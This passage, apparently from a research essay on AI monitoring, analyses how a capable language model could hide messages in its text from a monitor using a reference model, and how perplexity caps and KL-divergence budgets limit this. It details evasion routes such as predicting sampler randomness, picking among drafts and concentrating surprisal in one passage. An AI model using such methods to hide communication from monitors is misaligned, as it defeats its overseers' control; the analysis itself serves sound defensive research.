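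The boundary is less sharp for real models. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the average surprisal of a long text generated by a language model settles close to the model's average entropy over the steps of that text. This average entropy can differ from one text to the next. It may be high for a story full of invented names and low for a standard legal clause, so a cap that suits the story is much too loose for the clause.

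Developers have run into this problem when filtering prompts by perplexity to catch the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text to the list. These filters score a model's input, but a monitor scoring its output would face the same kinds of text.

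Mudireddy and colleagues suggest a threshold that adapts to the text. At each step the monitor calculates Q's entropy and the surprisal of the actual token. It accepts the text if the average surprisal is at most three standard deviations above the average entropy. In their plots of text that GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B had written themselves, the scores stayed within two standard deviations. A magazine article and a text from OpenAI's o1 Pro both scored several standard deviations too high under Llama 3.1 8B, so honest text from a stronger model would need a looser limit.

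They also give a formula by which at most one in nine of the model's own texts should fall more than three standard deviations away in either direction. The derivation treats a text's standard deviation as known in advance, so the bound can fail. For example, a model could write freely until its score passes the limit and then repeat one word forever with certainty. The repetition adds nothing to the excess surprisal or the standard deviation, so the text stays over the limit. With enough tokens, nearly every text would end up over it.

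Under an adaptive threshold, a capable model can also raise its own surprisal limit by steering the text towards passages where Q's predictions are very uncertain. The counting bound still holds, but L has to be the highest limit that the threshold could set for any text.

### A cap on each token, passage or document

So far the monitor has added up the surprisal of a whole document. It could also set a separate cap for each passage or each token. Short stretches of text vary more in average surprisal than long ones, and there are more of them to check, so they need looser caps to avoid false alarms. The table shows the caps that would reject about one in 1,000 of the toy model's own 1,000-token documents.

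| The cap applies to | Cap in bits | Cap per token | Most hidden bits per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 1,832 | 1.83 | about 1,820 |
| Each passage of 100 tokens | 206 | 2.06 | about 1,940 |
| Each passage of 10 tokens | 28 | 2.80 | 1,999 |
| Each token | 3 | 3.00 | 2,000 |

The last two caps barely limit hidden information, since a writer choosing among four tokens can't hide more than 2,000 bits in a document anyway. A limit below 3 bits on each token would ban C and D, although together they make up a quarter of the tokens Q generates.

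But a document cap has a different weakness, because the writer can make most of the text very predictable and put most of the surprisal in one passage. Suppose the cap is a perplexity of 4 and the text has 1,000 tokens, so the total is 2,000 bits. If 900 tokens use only half a bit each, the other 100 can use 1,550 bits, or 15.5 bits each, which is equivalent to choosing each token from about 46,000 equally likely ones. That passage would be gibberish to a human reader, but the document would pass. An additional cap of 300 bits on every 100 tokens would prevent this and still let a passage be somewhat more surprising than the document as a whole.

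*Baseline Defenses* gives some evidence that passage limits help. Its filters checked either whole prompts or windows of 10 tokens. Attack strings tuned to have low perplexity could almost always get past the whole-prompt filter, but strings of 10 tokens passed the windowed filter only 32% of the time, and strings of 20 tokens 17%. These rates may not carry over to hidden information, because the attackers were trying to change a model's behaviour, which is harder than picking unusual words to encode a message.

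None of these caps limits the total amount of hidden information over time. A hundred documents of 1,000 tokens, each at a perplexity of 4, can together carry up to 200,000 bits. To limit the total, the monitor would have to add up surprisal across documents and stop the model when the sum reached a fixed budget.

### Text that is too predictable

A very low perplexity can be just as strange as a high one. The reference model almost never writes 1,000 tokens that are all individually likely, just as a fair die almost never goes 100 throws without a six. The toy writer that always writes A is an extreme case, since Q would produce 1,000 As in a row with probability 2^−1000.

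Mudireddy and colleagues found real examples in famous books. Over an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 0.11 bits per token, apparently because it had memorised the passage. The excerpt's surprisal was several standard deviations below even that. They estimate that ordinary sampling from the model would diverge from the original after about 100 tokens. A monitor that saw a long, perfect copy would therefore have good reason to think that ordinary sampling had not produced it.

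Unusually predictable text can also carry a message. The toy writer with β = 2 hides 1,187 bits in 1,000 tokens at a perplexity of 2.57, well below Q's own 3.36. The probability that Q would generate a text that predictable is at most about 2^−177. A writer could also send 10 bits by choosing which of 1,024 memorised passages to quote. The choice would add at least 10 bits of surprisal on average, but most of this would fall in the first few words, so the perplexity of a long quotation would be close to 1.

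A monitor could therefore set a lower limit as well as an upper one and accept only texts whose surprisal is close to that of Q's own text. This would catch the writer who always writes A and the one with β = 2. But text from a zero-divergence scheme would pass as often as Q's own text, and it could carry hidden bits up to Q's full entropy.

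## How much more can be hidden if some divergence from the reference is tolerated?

A developer who holds a new model to exactly the old model's distribution gains nothing from the new one, so it will want to allow some divergence. Let ε be the amount it allows, so that the output-distribution budget is D(P‖Q) ≤ ε. The most a text can hide on average is

C(ε) = the largest H(P) among all P with D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

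The hidden information, I(M;T|K), cannot exceed H(P). A sender can get within about two bits of H(P) per text by running a compressor backwards, as under a zero budget, but with P's probabilities instead of Q's.

Q has zero divergence from itself, so it satisfies every divergence budget, and C(ε) is at least H(Q) however small ε is. A perplexity cap can limit the hidden information to less than H(Q), but it then rejects most of Q's own text.

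### The best use of a budget

To find C(ε), it is easiest to work in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit on divergence with a price λ per unit of it. The writer then maximises

H(P) − λ·D(P‖Q)

Divergence is average surprisal minus entropy, so this equals (1+λ)·H(P) − λ·E_P[−ln Q]. As under a perplexity cap, the writer is trading entropy against average surprisal, and the best P is the tempered distribution Q^β/Z(β), now with β = λ/(1+λ). Since β lies between 0 and 1, the best P is always a hotter version of Q.

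The multiplier λ = β/(1−β) is the marginal number of extra bits the writer can hide per additional bit of divergence. It is 1 at a temperature of 2 and 4 at a temperature of 1.25, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches 1, where the divergence is zero. The writer therefore gains the most hidden bits per bit of divergence when the divergence is small.

Huang and colleagues prove the single-token version and also find that increasing the budget stops helping once ε reaches the divergence between the uniform distribution and Q, which is 0.25 bits in the toy model. From that point on, the sender does best by making all tokens equally likely. Below it, the divergence rises steadily with temperature, so the sender can find the right temperature by trial and error.

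### The formula for small budgets

Write β = 1 − t and let V be the variance of Q's surprisal. For small t, heating Q raises the average surprisal by about tV, while the divergence is only about t²V/2. A budget of ε therefore allows t = √(2ε/V), and

C(ε) ≈ H(Q) + √(2Vε)

with everything in nats. Strictly, the writer's entropy is its average surprisal minus its divergence, but for small budgets the divergence is much smaller than the square root. If V and ε are in bits, the last term becomes √(1.386·Vε).

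The toy model's surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits have a variance of 0.6875. The table compares the exact capacity with the formula.

| Budget ε, bits per token | Exact C(ε) | Formula | Extra bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.750 | 1.750 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.760 | 1.760 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.780 | 1.781 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.838 | 1.848 | 88 |
| 0.063 | 1.937 | 1.995 | 187 |
| 0.25 | 2.000 | 2.238 | 250 |

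The formula works well for small budgets but overestimates how much can be hidden with large ones. At a budget of 0.25 bits, it gives more than 2 bits, which is the most that a choice among four tokens can carry.

In the table, cutting the budget from 0.063 bits to 0.0001, a factor of more than 600, lowers the capacity by 9%. Tightening ε reduces only the excess over H(Q), and the monitor has to quarter the budget to halve that excess.

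Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in watermarks, hidden marks that identify the source of a text, in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*. They reject a divergence that averages over keys as a measure of how much a mark can convey. In their two-token example, that divergence is zero at both positions, yet a decoder can read one bit.

If the steps of a text are independent, the writer that hides the most uses the same temperature at every step. For small divergence budgets, it gains the most extra bits where surprisal varies most, which may not be where entropy is highest. A choice among 49 equally likely tokens has 5.6 bits of entropy, but raising the temperature there gains nothing because every token has the same surprisal. A step where one token has a 99% probability and another has 1% has only 0.08 bits of entropy, but the variance of its surprisal is 0.44.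 At a temperature of 2, the unlikely token would appear about 9% of the time instead of 1%.

Huang and colleagues observe that a loose limit on divergence at steps where the next token is nearly certain leads to unusual tokens and less fluent writing. They instead set each step's budget in proportion to its entropy, which reduces capacity somewhat.

### What the budget does achieve

A small budget guarantees that the texts look like Q's under any test that doesn't use the key. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which processing a text cannot increase a divergence. A monitor's test counts as processing because it reduces a text to a verdict of "suspicious" or "fine".

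Let a be the test's false-alarm rate, the share of Q's own texts that it flags, and let m be its miss rate, the share of the altered texts that it passes. The verdicts can't differ by more than the texts do, so

a·log2(a/(1−m)) + (1−a)·log2((1−a)/m) ≤ D(Q‖P)

This is Cachin's bound, which *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) derives in the same way. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, the bound reduces to m ≥ 2^−D(Q‖P). With a divergence of 1 bit, such a monitor misses at least half of the altered texts.

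For the output-distribution budget, which limits the reverse divergence, the two errors change places:

m·log2(m/(1−a)) + (1−m)·log2((1−m)/a) ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

Now the simple limit applies to a monitor with no misses, whose false-alarm rate must be at least 2^−ε. With a budget of 1 bit per text, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of Q's texts can catch at most 28% of the altered ones. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) uses a cruder bound that is easier to remember, a + m ≥ 1 − √D(P‖Q), with the divergence in nats. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, even the best test has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for a monitor that flags texts at random.

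These bounds limit the sender's risk of detection. They also help the developer, because the "test" can be any property of a text, such as whether it contains working instructions for a weapon. If one in a million of Q's texts has the property, a budget of 1 bit per text keeps the share below about 7%. That is far more than one in a million, but it does limit openly harmful text, and a smaller ε makes the limit stricter. The limit doesn't apply to the hidden message, because whether a text means "yes" or "no" to a receiver with the key isn't a property of the text alone.

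*A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) argues that KL divergence alone fails to capture the full complexity of natural language. This objection is fair if the text must pass as human writing, since text that matches a language model perfectly may still differ from what people write. It is weaker here because the monitor compares the text with the reference model.

### How evidence adds up

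The bounds above apply to all the text the monitor sees, and the divergences of independent texts add up. A tiny per-token budget can therefore become a large one over a whole document.

At a temperature of 2, the toy writer has a divergence of 0.063 bits per token, which gives the monitor 63 bits of evidence on average over 1,000 tokens. The surprisal of its text is more than nine standard deviations above the average for Q's own text, so a single document of this length is enough to expose it.

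The monitor doesn't have to estimate a distribution over texts to do this. For a tempered writer,

log2(P/Q) = (1−β)·surprisal − log2 Z(β)

so all the evidence in a text is in its surprisal, and the ordinary perplexity check is the best possible test. (In a real language model, heating each token separately adds a correction at every step, which anyone with Q's weights can compute.) A writer who uses the budget to hide as much as possible is thus unusually easy to test for.

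Ker gives the general result that when a sender hides information at a fixed rate and the output differs from the innocent distribution, the chance of a missed detection falls exponentially with the length of the text. In the toy model, this chance halves about every 16 tokens once the text is long. A sender who wants to stay hidden for a long time has to keep the total divergence fixed, so the divergence per token has to shrink as the text grows.

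Suppose the total budget is E for the whole text of n tokens. Each token then gets E/n, and the small-budget formula gives a total capacity of

n·H(Q) + √(2VEn)

For 1,000 toy tokens, the first term is 1,750 bits and the second, with E = 1 bit, is about 31 bits. For a million tokens, the first is 1.75 million bits and the second is about 980.

Intuitively, the extra bits grow with the square root of the length because they have to fit within the natural variation in surprisal among Q's own texts. This variation has a standard deviation of √(Vn), and the formula allows the writer to add √(2E) standard deviations, with E in nats. For E = 1 bit, that is 1.18 standard deviations.

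### The square-root law

Researchers who hide data in images found this square root before anyone used language models to hide data. According to Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, an experimental study in 2004 suggested that safe capacity grows more slowly than the size of the cover, and the first proof of a square-root law followed in 2006. Ker still recommends the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems, whose output doesn't match innocent covers exactly.

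Ker's simplest version models an image as n independent pixels, each black or white. A pixel is white with probability p if untouched and q if it carries hidden data. If the hidden data take up many more than √n pixels, a monitor can become arbitrarily accurate by counting the image's white pixels. If they take up far fewer than √n, every test becomes nearly useless.

To see why, let p be 0.6 and q be 0.5. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of about 49. Using 100 pixels for data lowers the expected number by 10, which is too little to notice, but using 5,000 lowers it by 500, which is easy to detect. An image with 100 times as many pixels has only 10 times the standard deviation, so the sender can safely use only about 10 times as many pixels for data.

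Real pixels aren't independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers*, extended the law to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before. The theorem holds only if hiding a message changes the distribution of the covers. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity*, tested three actual hiding methods and found that the performance of the detectors of the time followed the law.

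Radio engineers found the same law for covert communication, in which the sender wants to hide that the transmitter is on. When it is off, the warden hears only noise. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) limits the total divergence to δ and works out how much the sender can transmit in n uses of the channel. One channel it considers has k symbols, and an error is equally likely to turn a symbol into any of the others. For long transmissions, the limit on this channel is √(2Vδn) nats, where V is the variance of the noise's surprisal.

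This is the second term of the formula for text, without the n·H(Q) term before it. That term is missing because radio noise comes from the surroundings, so the sender can't use its entropy to carry a message. If the sender controls how a language model's tokens are chosen, it can replace all of the randomness in that choice with its own encrypted message.

Wang and colleagues show that a sender can exceed the square-root limit exactly when the signals it can send can be mixed to produce the same distribution as silence. Their examples use a channel that carries one of two symbols and flips it with probability p. In the first, silence means always sending one of the symbols, so every use of the other leaves a trace. With p = 0.083 (the best case), δ = 0.01 nats and 10,000 uses of the channel, the square-root formula allows about 14 bits. In the second, silence produces the two symbols equally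 often at random. A sender who also uses both equally often produces the same distribution as silence, and with the same p and number of uses it can transmit about 5,900 bits.

The one-bit scheme on the toy model meets this condition. A sender can meet it for any reference model, because Q is a mixture of single texts and the sender can choose which one to write. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that this write access to the cover lets steganography break the square-root law and hide a number of bits proportional to n.

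*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) says square-root results "should still be taken with a pinch of salt", because some models of steganography allow linear growth, and the difference seems to depend on which methods researchers consider realistic.

### Which case fits a language model

Filler, Ker and Fridrich studied imperfect systems because neither side knows the exact distribution of digital photographs, and they doubted that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for such complex covers. They were probably right about photographs, but a reference model's weights specify its distribution exactly.

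The linear case applies to a capable model that has those weights or can otherwise compute Q's probabilities. Li and colleagues prove a matching rate for hidden marks that leave the output distribution unchanged. A decoder that knows the exact text and the set of possible keys needs about ℓ/h tokens to recover ℓ bits, where h is the model's entropy per token. At the 0.62 bits per token measured earlier for Llama 3 chat, a 100-bit message needs about 160 tokens.

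The outcome is less clear if the capable model has read a lot of the old model's text but can't see its probabilities. Suppose its imitation of Q has a divergence of d bits per token. Under a total budget of E bits, it can write about E/d tokens. With d = 0.001 and E = 1, that is 1,000 tokens, which on the toy model could carry about 1,750 bits, far more than the roughly 30 bits from the square-root term. An imperfect imitation therefore limits how many tokens the sender can write, but the sender can still hide information in them at nearly the full rate.

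The imitation also improves with more sample text. The toy model has only three free probabilities, and estimating them from N sample tokens leaves an expected divergence of about 3/(2N) nats per token. A sender who has seen a million tokens can therefore write another million with an expected total divergence of about 2.2 bits. This calculation gives no useful guarantee for a real language model, which has billions of parameters, and nobody seems to have measured how closely a strong model can imitate a weak one's probabilities from text alone.

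For simple sources, a sender can match the distribution perfectly without estimating anything. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) does this for any source in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. With independent tokens, for example, the pair AB is as likely as BA. The sender can draw ordinary pairs from Q and, whenever the two tokens differ, use their order to send one bit of an encrypted message. On the toy model, the two tokens differ in about 66% of pairs, so this hides 0.33 bits per token with zero divergence. The method seems unlikely to work on ordinary prose, where the next word can depend on everything before it and a long context almost never occurs twice.

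An imitation can also fail badly when the sender lacks context. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, model innocent text as a process whose next output depends on its past, and find that a sender who knows too little of that past can suffer "catastrophic results". A monitor could exploit this by running the reference model with a private prompt hidden from the capable model, which would then match the wrong distribution.

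But a capable model that hides nothing would also fail that check, which is the main difficulty with using the square-root law as a defence. The law limits a sender only when the total divergence stays small. Suppose such a model differs from the older reference model by 0.1 bits per token. It would use up a total budget of 1 bit after about ten tokens, and its divergence would reach 100 bits in a 1,000-token answer.

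The developer therefore has to set a budget that grows with the length of the text and is large enough for the new model's honest writing. The sender can then use its own honest distribution, which it knows exactly, instead of imitating Q, and hide a message in the choice among texts it might have written anyway. The divergence the monitor measures is the same with or without a message, and the hidden message can use the full entropy of the new model's own text.

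## When does a divergence budget cap the hidden bits themselves?

An output-distribution budget always allows at least as many hidden bits as Q's entropy. A sampling-distribution budget is much stricter, because a budget of 10 bits allows at most 10 hidden bits.

The monitor doesn't have to estimate this divergence from samples, because at every step it can compare the capable model's probabilities directly with Q's.

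### Why every hidden bit costs a bit of budget

Leave keys aside at first. Let P_m be the probabilities of all possible texts when the capable model is hiding message m, and let P be the average of these distributions over the messages. For any text,

log2(P_m/Q) = log2(P_m/P) + log2(P/Q)

because P cancels out. Now average all three terms over the messages and over the texts that the model writes for each one.

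The left-hand side becomes the average of D(P_m‖Q), which is the quantity the budget limits. The first term on the right is the average of −log2 P minus the average of −log2 P_m. Those two averages are H(T) and H(T|M), so their difference is the mutual information I(M;T). The last term depends on the text alone, and its average is D(P‖Q). Writing E_m for an average over messages,

E_m[D(P_m‖Q)] = I(M;T) + D(P‖Q)

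Polyanskiy and Wu call this the "golden formula". A divergence is never negative, so

I(M;T) ≤ E_m[D(P_m‖Q)]

The hidden bits can't exceed the budget. If the budget is zero, every P_m equals Q, so the text has the same distribution whatever the message is.

The identity divides the budget between the message and the divergence visible in the texts. The toy writer who always writes A diverges by 1 bit per token but can send only one message, so its whole budget goes to visible divergence. If a writer's distributions P_m average to exactly Q, there is no visible divergence and the message gets the whole budget.

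The bound can also be seen geometrically, with Q as the centre of a circle, the distributions P_m as points around it, and divergence as the distance from the centre. If every point is within ε bits of Q, the text carries at most ε hidden bits, however likely the different messages are. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the most a sender can convey with a finite set of distributions equals the radius of the smallest such circle that contains them all. If Q isn't at the centre of that smallest circle, the developer needs a larger budget to cover the same points, so the bound still holds but is looser.

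### Shared keys and long texts

A shared key doesn't raise the limit. Treat the message and the key together as one larger message and apply the identity to the pair. The information that the text carries about the pair then splits into what it reveals about the key and what it reveals about the message to someone who has the key:

E_{m,k}[D(P_{m,k}‖Q)] = I(M;T|K) + I(K;T) + D(P‖Q)

The first term on the right is the number of hidden bits, and none of the terms can be negative. A key can reduce the last two terms to zero, as in the one-bit scheme on the toy model, so that the whole budget is available for the message.

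By the chain rule, the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If the divergence is at most δ bits at every step, a text of n tokens can hide at most nδ bits. With δ = 0.01, this limit is 10 bits in 1,000 tokens, compared with 1,838 bits under an output-distribution budget of the same size on the toy model.

The chain rule doesn't assume that the steps are independent, so the bound still holds if the capable model changes its encoding after the sampler picks an inconvenient token. If the length varies, n is the average length. The bound also covers conversations in which users or software tools reply between the model's turns, as long as each reply depends only on the transcript so far. Given the same transcript, such a reply is equally likely under both distributions, so it adds nothing to the divergence. A receiver who gets a paraphrase, or splits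 the text into different tokens, can't recover more hidden information than the original tokens carry.

The limit is still an average, so with a budget of 10 bits per text, a model could behave exactly like Q in 99 texts out of 100 and hide up to 1,000 bits in the remaining one. A developer can prevent this by applying the budget to each text separately, whatever the message and key.

Even then, a message much longer than the budget can sometimes get through. Suppose the message is 100 random bits and each text has a KL budget of 10 bits. The capable model can give the text that carries the whole message a probability of about 10% and otherwise write like Q. An inequality in Polyanskiy and Wu's book shows that it can't do much better. If s is the probability that the receiver decodes the message correctly, then 100·s is at most 10 + 1, so s is at most 11%. A max-divergence budget of 10 bits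 would prevent this, because no text could be more than 2^10 times as likely as under Q, and the receiver would decode the message correctly with a probability of at most 2^−90.

### Does a KL penalty leave free places to hide things?

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes how hidden messages might develop during training. A model learns from its own successful chains of reasoning, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. At first, many features of the text are random and unrelated to the task. Some of them happen to correlate with success, and according to the paper, the KL penalty pushes these correlations into a "null space" where it no longer penalises them.

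If the penalty applies to the sampling probabilities, the identity rules out a null space of this kind, because each hidden bit adds at least one bit of divergence wherever the model puts it. But the penalty does affect where the model hides information, since some choices add more divergence than others. Suppose the model hides one bit by choosing outright between two tokens. If Q gives each token a probability of ½, this adds exactly 1 bit of divergence. If Q gives them 99% and 1%, it adds an average of 3.3 bits, of which 2.3 are visible divergence. The penalty therefore favors hiding information in choices that are hard to predict from Q, such as the choice between two synonyms, where hiding a bit creates no visible divergence.

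A penalty is also weaker than a cap. It subtracts reward for each bit of divergence, so a model will still diverge to carry a hidden bit whenever that bit adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

### The same budget measured in two places

On the toy model, a divergence budget of 0.25 bits per token allows 2 hidden bits per token when divergence is measured on outputs, but only 0.25 when it is measured on sampling probabilities.

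To reach 0.25, the capable model can use a weaker version of the one-bit scheme. When the coded bit is 0, it gives A a probability of 0.786 and divides the rest among B, C and D in their usual proportions. When the coded bit is 1, it gives B, C and D a total of 0.786 and A the remaining 0.214. Either way, the divergence from Q is

0.786·log2(0.786/0.5) + 0.214·log2(0.214/0.5) = 0.25 bits

If each coded bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the token probabilities average out to exactly Q's. The visible divergence is then zero, and by the identity each token carries 0.25 bits. The receiver misreads about 21% of the coded bits, so the sender must add redundancy, using at least four tokens per message bit.

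If the sender has no key and the coded bit is 0 90% of the time, the same two distributions carry less hidden information. Token A now appears 73% of the time, so the texts have a visible divergence of 0.156 bits per token, which leaves 0.094 bits per token for the message.

| Budget, bits per token | Most hidden bits if measured on outputs | Most hidden bits if measured on sampling probabilities |
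|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.750 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.838 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 2.000 | 0.250 |
| 1.00 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.75 | 2.000 | 1.750 |
| 2.00 | 2.000 | 1.937 |
| 2.25 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

A sender can use its whole sampling budget for hidden bits as long as the budget is no larger than Q's entropy, which is 1.75 bits here. It can use the message to pick a token with Q's probabilities, write that token some of the time, and otherwise draw a fresh one from Q. The more often it writes the chosen token, the more it hides, up to the full 1.75 bits when it always does. With a larger budget, the sender chooses every token outright. The divergence for each choice is then the token's surprisal, so the budget caps average surprisal. A budget of 2 bits therefore allows 1.937 hidden bits, the same as a perplexity cap of 4.

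For divergence measured on outputs, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives an opposite kind of bound, which subtracts divergence instead of adding it. The hidden bits are at most the entropy of the text minus its divergence from innocent text. This bound applies only when the divergence is close to zero, so the toy writer who uses all four tokens equally often can still hide the full 2 bits despite its divergence.

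### Who controls the random numbers, and who knows them

The proof assumes that the sampler draws each token with exactly the probabilities the monitor measured. A capable model that picks its own random numbers breaks this assumption, and on the toy model it could hide 1.75 bits per token while the reported divergence is zero. The identity still holds for the true probabilities, which are 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, but the monitor didn't measure those.

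A model can exceed the cap just by predicting the sampler's random numbers. Suppose Q gives two tokens a probability of 0.50 each, and the sampler writes the first one if its random number is below that token's probability. A model that predicts the next number will be 0.48 can force the second token by lowering the first one's probability to 0.47. The monitor records a divergence of 0.003 bits, but the model could have produced either token, so the choice carries 1 bit.

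A model could also choose between finished texts. If the sampler draws 1,024 drafts exactly from Q and the capable model picks the one to send, no sampling step diverges from Q, but the choice can convey up to 10 bits. It can't convey more, because no text is more than 1,024 times as likely to be sent as it would be under Q. A developer who allows this has to count log2 of the number of drafts against the budget.

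The cap also requires that the receiver not know the sampler's random numbers. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of ½ under Q. The capable model changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 to send a 0, and to 0.4 and 0.6 to send a 1. The divergence is 0.029 bits in both cases, and a receiver who sees only the text learns at most that much. But a receiver who also knows that the random number was 0.5 can read the message with certainty, because that number produces the first token if the message is 0 and the second if it is 1. The same is true of any number between 0.4 and 0.6, while numbers outside that range produce the same token for either message. The random number falls inside the range 20% of the time, so the receiver learns 0.2 bits on average, about seven times the divergence.

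Smaller tilts widen the gap, because halving the tilt halves the leak but cuts the divergence to a quarter. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, 1,000 tokens use about 0.29 bits of budget and can reveal 20 bits to a receiver who knows the random numbers. A receiver who learns the numbers later can still decode saved text. The developer therefore needs to build and guard the sampling software so that the model can't influence or predict the random numbers and they stay secret afterwards.

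The proof also relies on Q being the same for every hidden message. If the prompt contains the message, as it might with a password, the monitor has to run Q on a version of the prompt without it. Otherwise a model with zero divergence from Q will leak whatever Q would have leaked.

### Measuring before the token is chosen

Temperature and truncation change the model's probabilities before the sampler draws a token, so the monitor has to compare the resulting probabilities. An apparent counterexample to the bound shows why.

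Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, prove a theorem about how little a model has to change its probabilities to make a different token the most likely one. They use it to calculate that a model could hide 10 bits in a token with a KL divergence of about 0.038 bits. If this figure were the divergence of the sampling distribution, the identity would be false.

But the calculation uses the probabilities before the software picks the most likely token. Software that always picks the top token gives it a probability of 1, even if it was only slightly more likely than the next one, so the divergence of the actual choice is the token's surprisal under the reference model. If the token conveys one of 1,024 equally likely messages, its average surprisal is at least 10 bits, so the 10 hidden bits use at least 10 bits of the divergence budget.

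The figure of 0.038 is also a best case, because it assumes that the token the message requires is always the second most likely one, with a probability of 0.3 under the reference model. This can't be true for 1,024 messages that each require a different token. In the same example, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for the others. If 1,022 other tokens share that 0.2 equally, the theorem's formula gives an average of about 1.8 bits instead of 0.038.

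### The direction of the divergence

The bound applies only when the capable model's distribution comes first in the divergence, as in D(P_m‖Q). If the budget limits D(Q‖P_m) instead, the text can hide a lot of information even when the budget is small.

Suppose Q finds 1,024 tokens equally likely, and the message picks one of them. Half the time the capable model writes the chosen token, and half the time it draws a token from Q. The chosen token then has a probability of just over ½, and each of the others has half its usual probability. The two divergences are

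D(Q‖P_m) = 0.99 bits

D(P_m‖Q) = 4.0 bits

The messages are equally likely, so the tokens have Q's distribution on average, and the identity gives 4.0 hidden bits.

The first figure is low because D(Q‖P_m) averages over the tokens that Q would write. Q would write the chosen token only once in 1,024 times, so that token barely affects the average. Every other token has lost half its probability, which gives a log ratio of log2 2, or 1 bit, whatever the number of tokens. With about a million equally likely tokens, the same method hides 9 bits, and D(Q‖P_m) is still below 1 bit.

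The gap is even larger for whole texts. The capable model could use a coin flip from the external sampler to choose between writing an honest text from Q and writing the text that encodes its message. For 1,000 tokens of the toy model, D(Q‖P_m) is then at most 1 bit for the entire text, but the text hides about 874 bits on average. Putting Q first can also flag a harmless model, because D(Q‖P) is infinite for any model that never writes the toy model's C or D.

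Westphal and colleagues' second theorem, on perplexity, uses this reversed direction. It considers a model that conveys one of n equally likely messages in each token and gives a lower bound on its perplexity:

perplexity ≥ 2^((n−1)/n)

For n = 1,024 the bound is just under 2, and it does not exceed 2 for any n. Westphal and colleagues conclude that a model can hide large amounts of information while its perplexity stays in the range expected from ordinary fine-tuning.

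The proof, however, measures the surprisal of the reference model's most likely token under the covert model. With probability 1/n, this is also the token required to encode the message, and the covert model can give it a probability of 1, so its surprisal is 0 bits. Otherwise, the covert model can give the two tokens a probability of ½ each, with the tie going to the required token, so the most likely token has a surprisal of 1 bit. The average is (n−1)/n bits, which gives the exponent.

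When a monitor scores the capable model's text under the reference model, the average surprisal is at least the information the text carries, log2 n bits per token, so the perplexity is at least n. Text with 10 hidden bits per token would have a perplexity of at least 1,024. The theorem is therefore no evidence that such text could pass an ordinary perplexity cap.

In their experiments, Westphal and colleagues measure the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. A budget on that average caps the hidden bits if the monitor applies it to the true sampling probabilities. Neither divergence can be negative, so D(P_m‖Q) is at most twice the average, and the number of hidden bits is therefore also at most twice the average.

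### What useful work costs

The improvements that the developer wants from the capable model come out of the same budget as hidden messages. Let U be the open content that the capable model adds, such as the right answer to a question. The proof treats U as one more message, which gives

I(U;T) + I(M;T|K,U) ≤ budget

Every bit that goes on the answer is unavailable for the hidden message, and vice versa. The monitor sees only the total.

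An example in *To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* shows how little divergence an answer may need. A doctor asks an AI system which of two drugs to give a patient. The reply may run to a dozen tokens or more, but the doctor needs only one bit from it. If the reference model finds both drugs equally likely and the capable model always names the right one, the divergence is 1 bit, provided the rest of the reply follows the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model would name the right drug only once in 100 replies, the divergence rises to 6.6 bits.

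If Q gives a good answer with probability q, the capable model can always give one with a divergence of log2(1/q) bits by writing exactly as Q writes when Q succeeds. This divergence doesn't depend on the answer's length, so a proof that Q finds once in 1,000 attempts requires 10 bits whether it is one page long or ten. Raising the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two requires only 4 bits.

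A budget of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a 1,000-token answer, so it would be just enough to solve such a problem every time. A dishonest model could instead use the 10 bits to solve the problem half the time and hide 6 bits of information, or ignore the problem and hide 10. These figures don't show whether 10 hidden bits could do any harm.

An honest capable model will probably diverge from Q by more than this, because its own habits of wording add divergence even where they don't improve the answer. At the 0.1 bits per token assumed earlier, a 1,000-token answer needs a budget of 100 bits. A dishonest model with the same budget could imitate Q's style closely, use 10 bits for the answer and hide 90 bits.

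But 100 bits is still a real limit, since an output-distribution budget of 0.1 bits per token would leave room for more than 1,900 bits in 1,000 tokens of toy text. A developer can also set a smaller sampling budget by training the capable model to keep to Q's wording wherever the wording doesn't matter, because honest answers then use less of the budget.

The KL-divergence needed for useful work also depends on what the reference model already predicts. *To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* includes a toy experiment in which a model had to earn reward while staying within a KL budget. At small budgets, it could earn more with a reference model trained to predict the sequences than with an untrained one. At large budgets, it did better with the untrained reference, because the trained one assigned high probability to answers unrelated to the reward, and moving away from those answers required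 a large KL-divergence.

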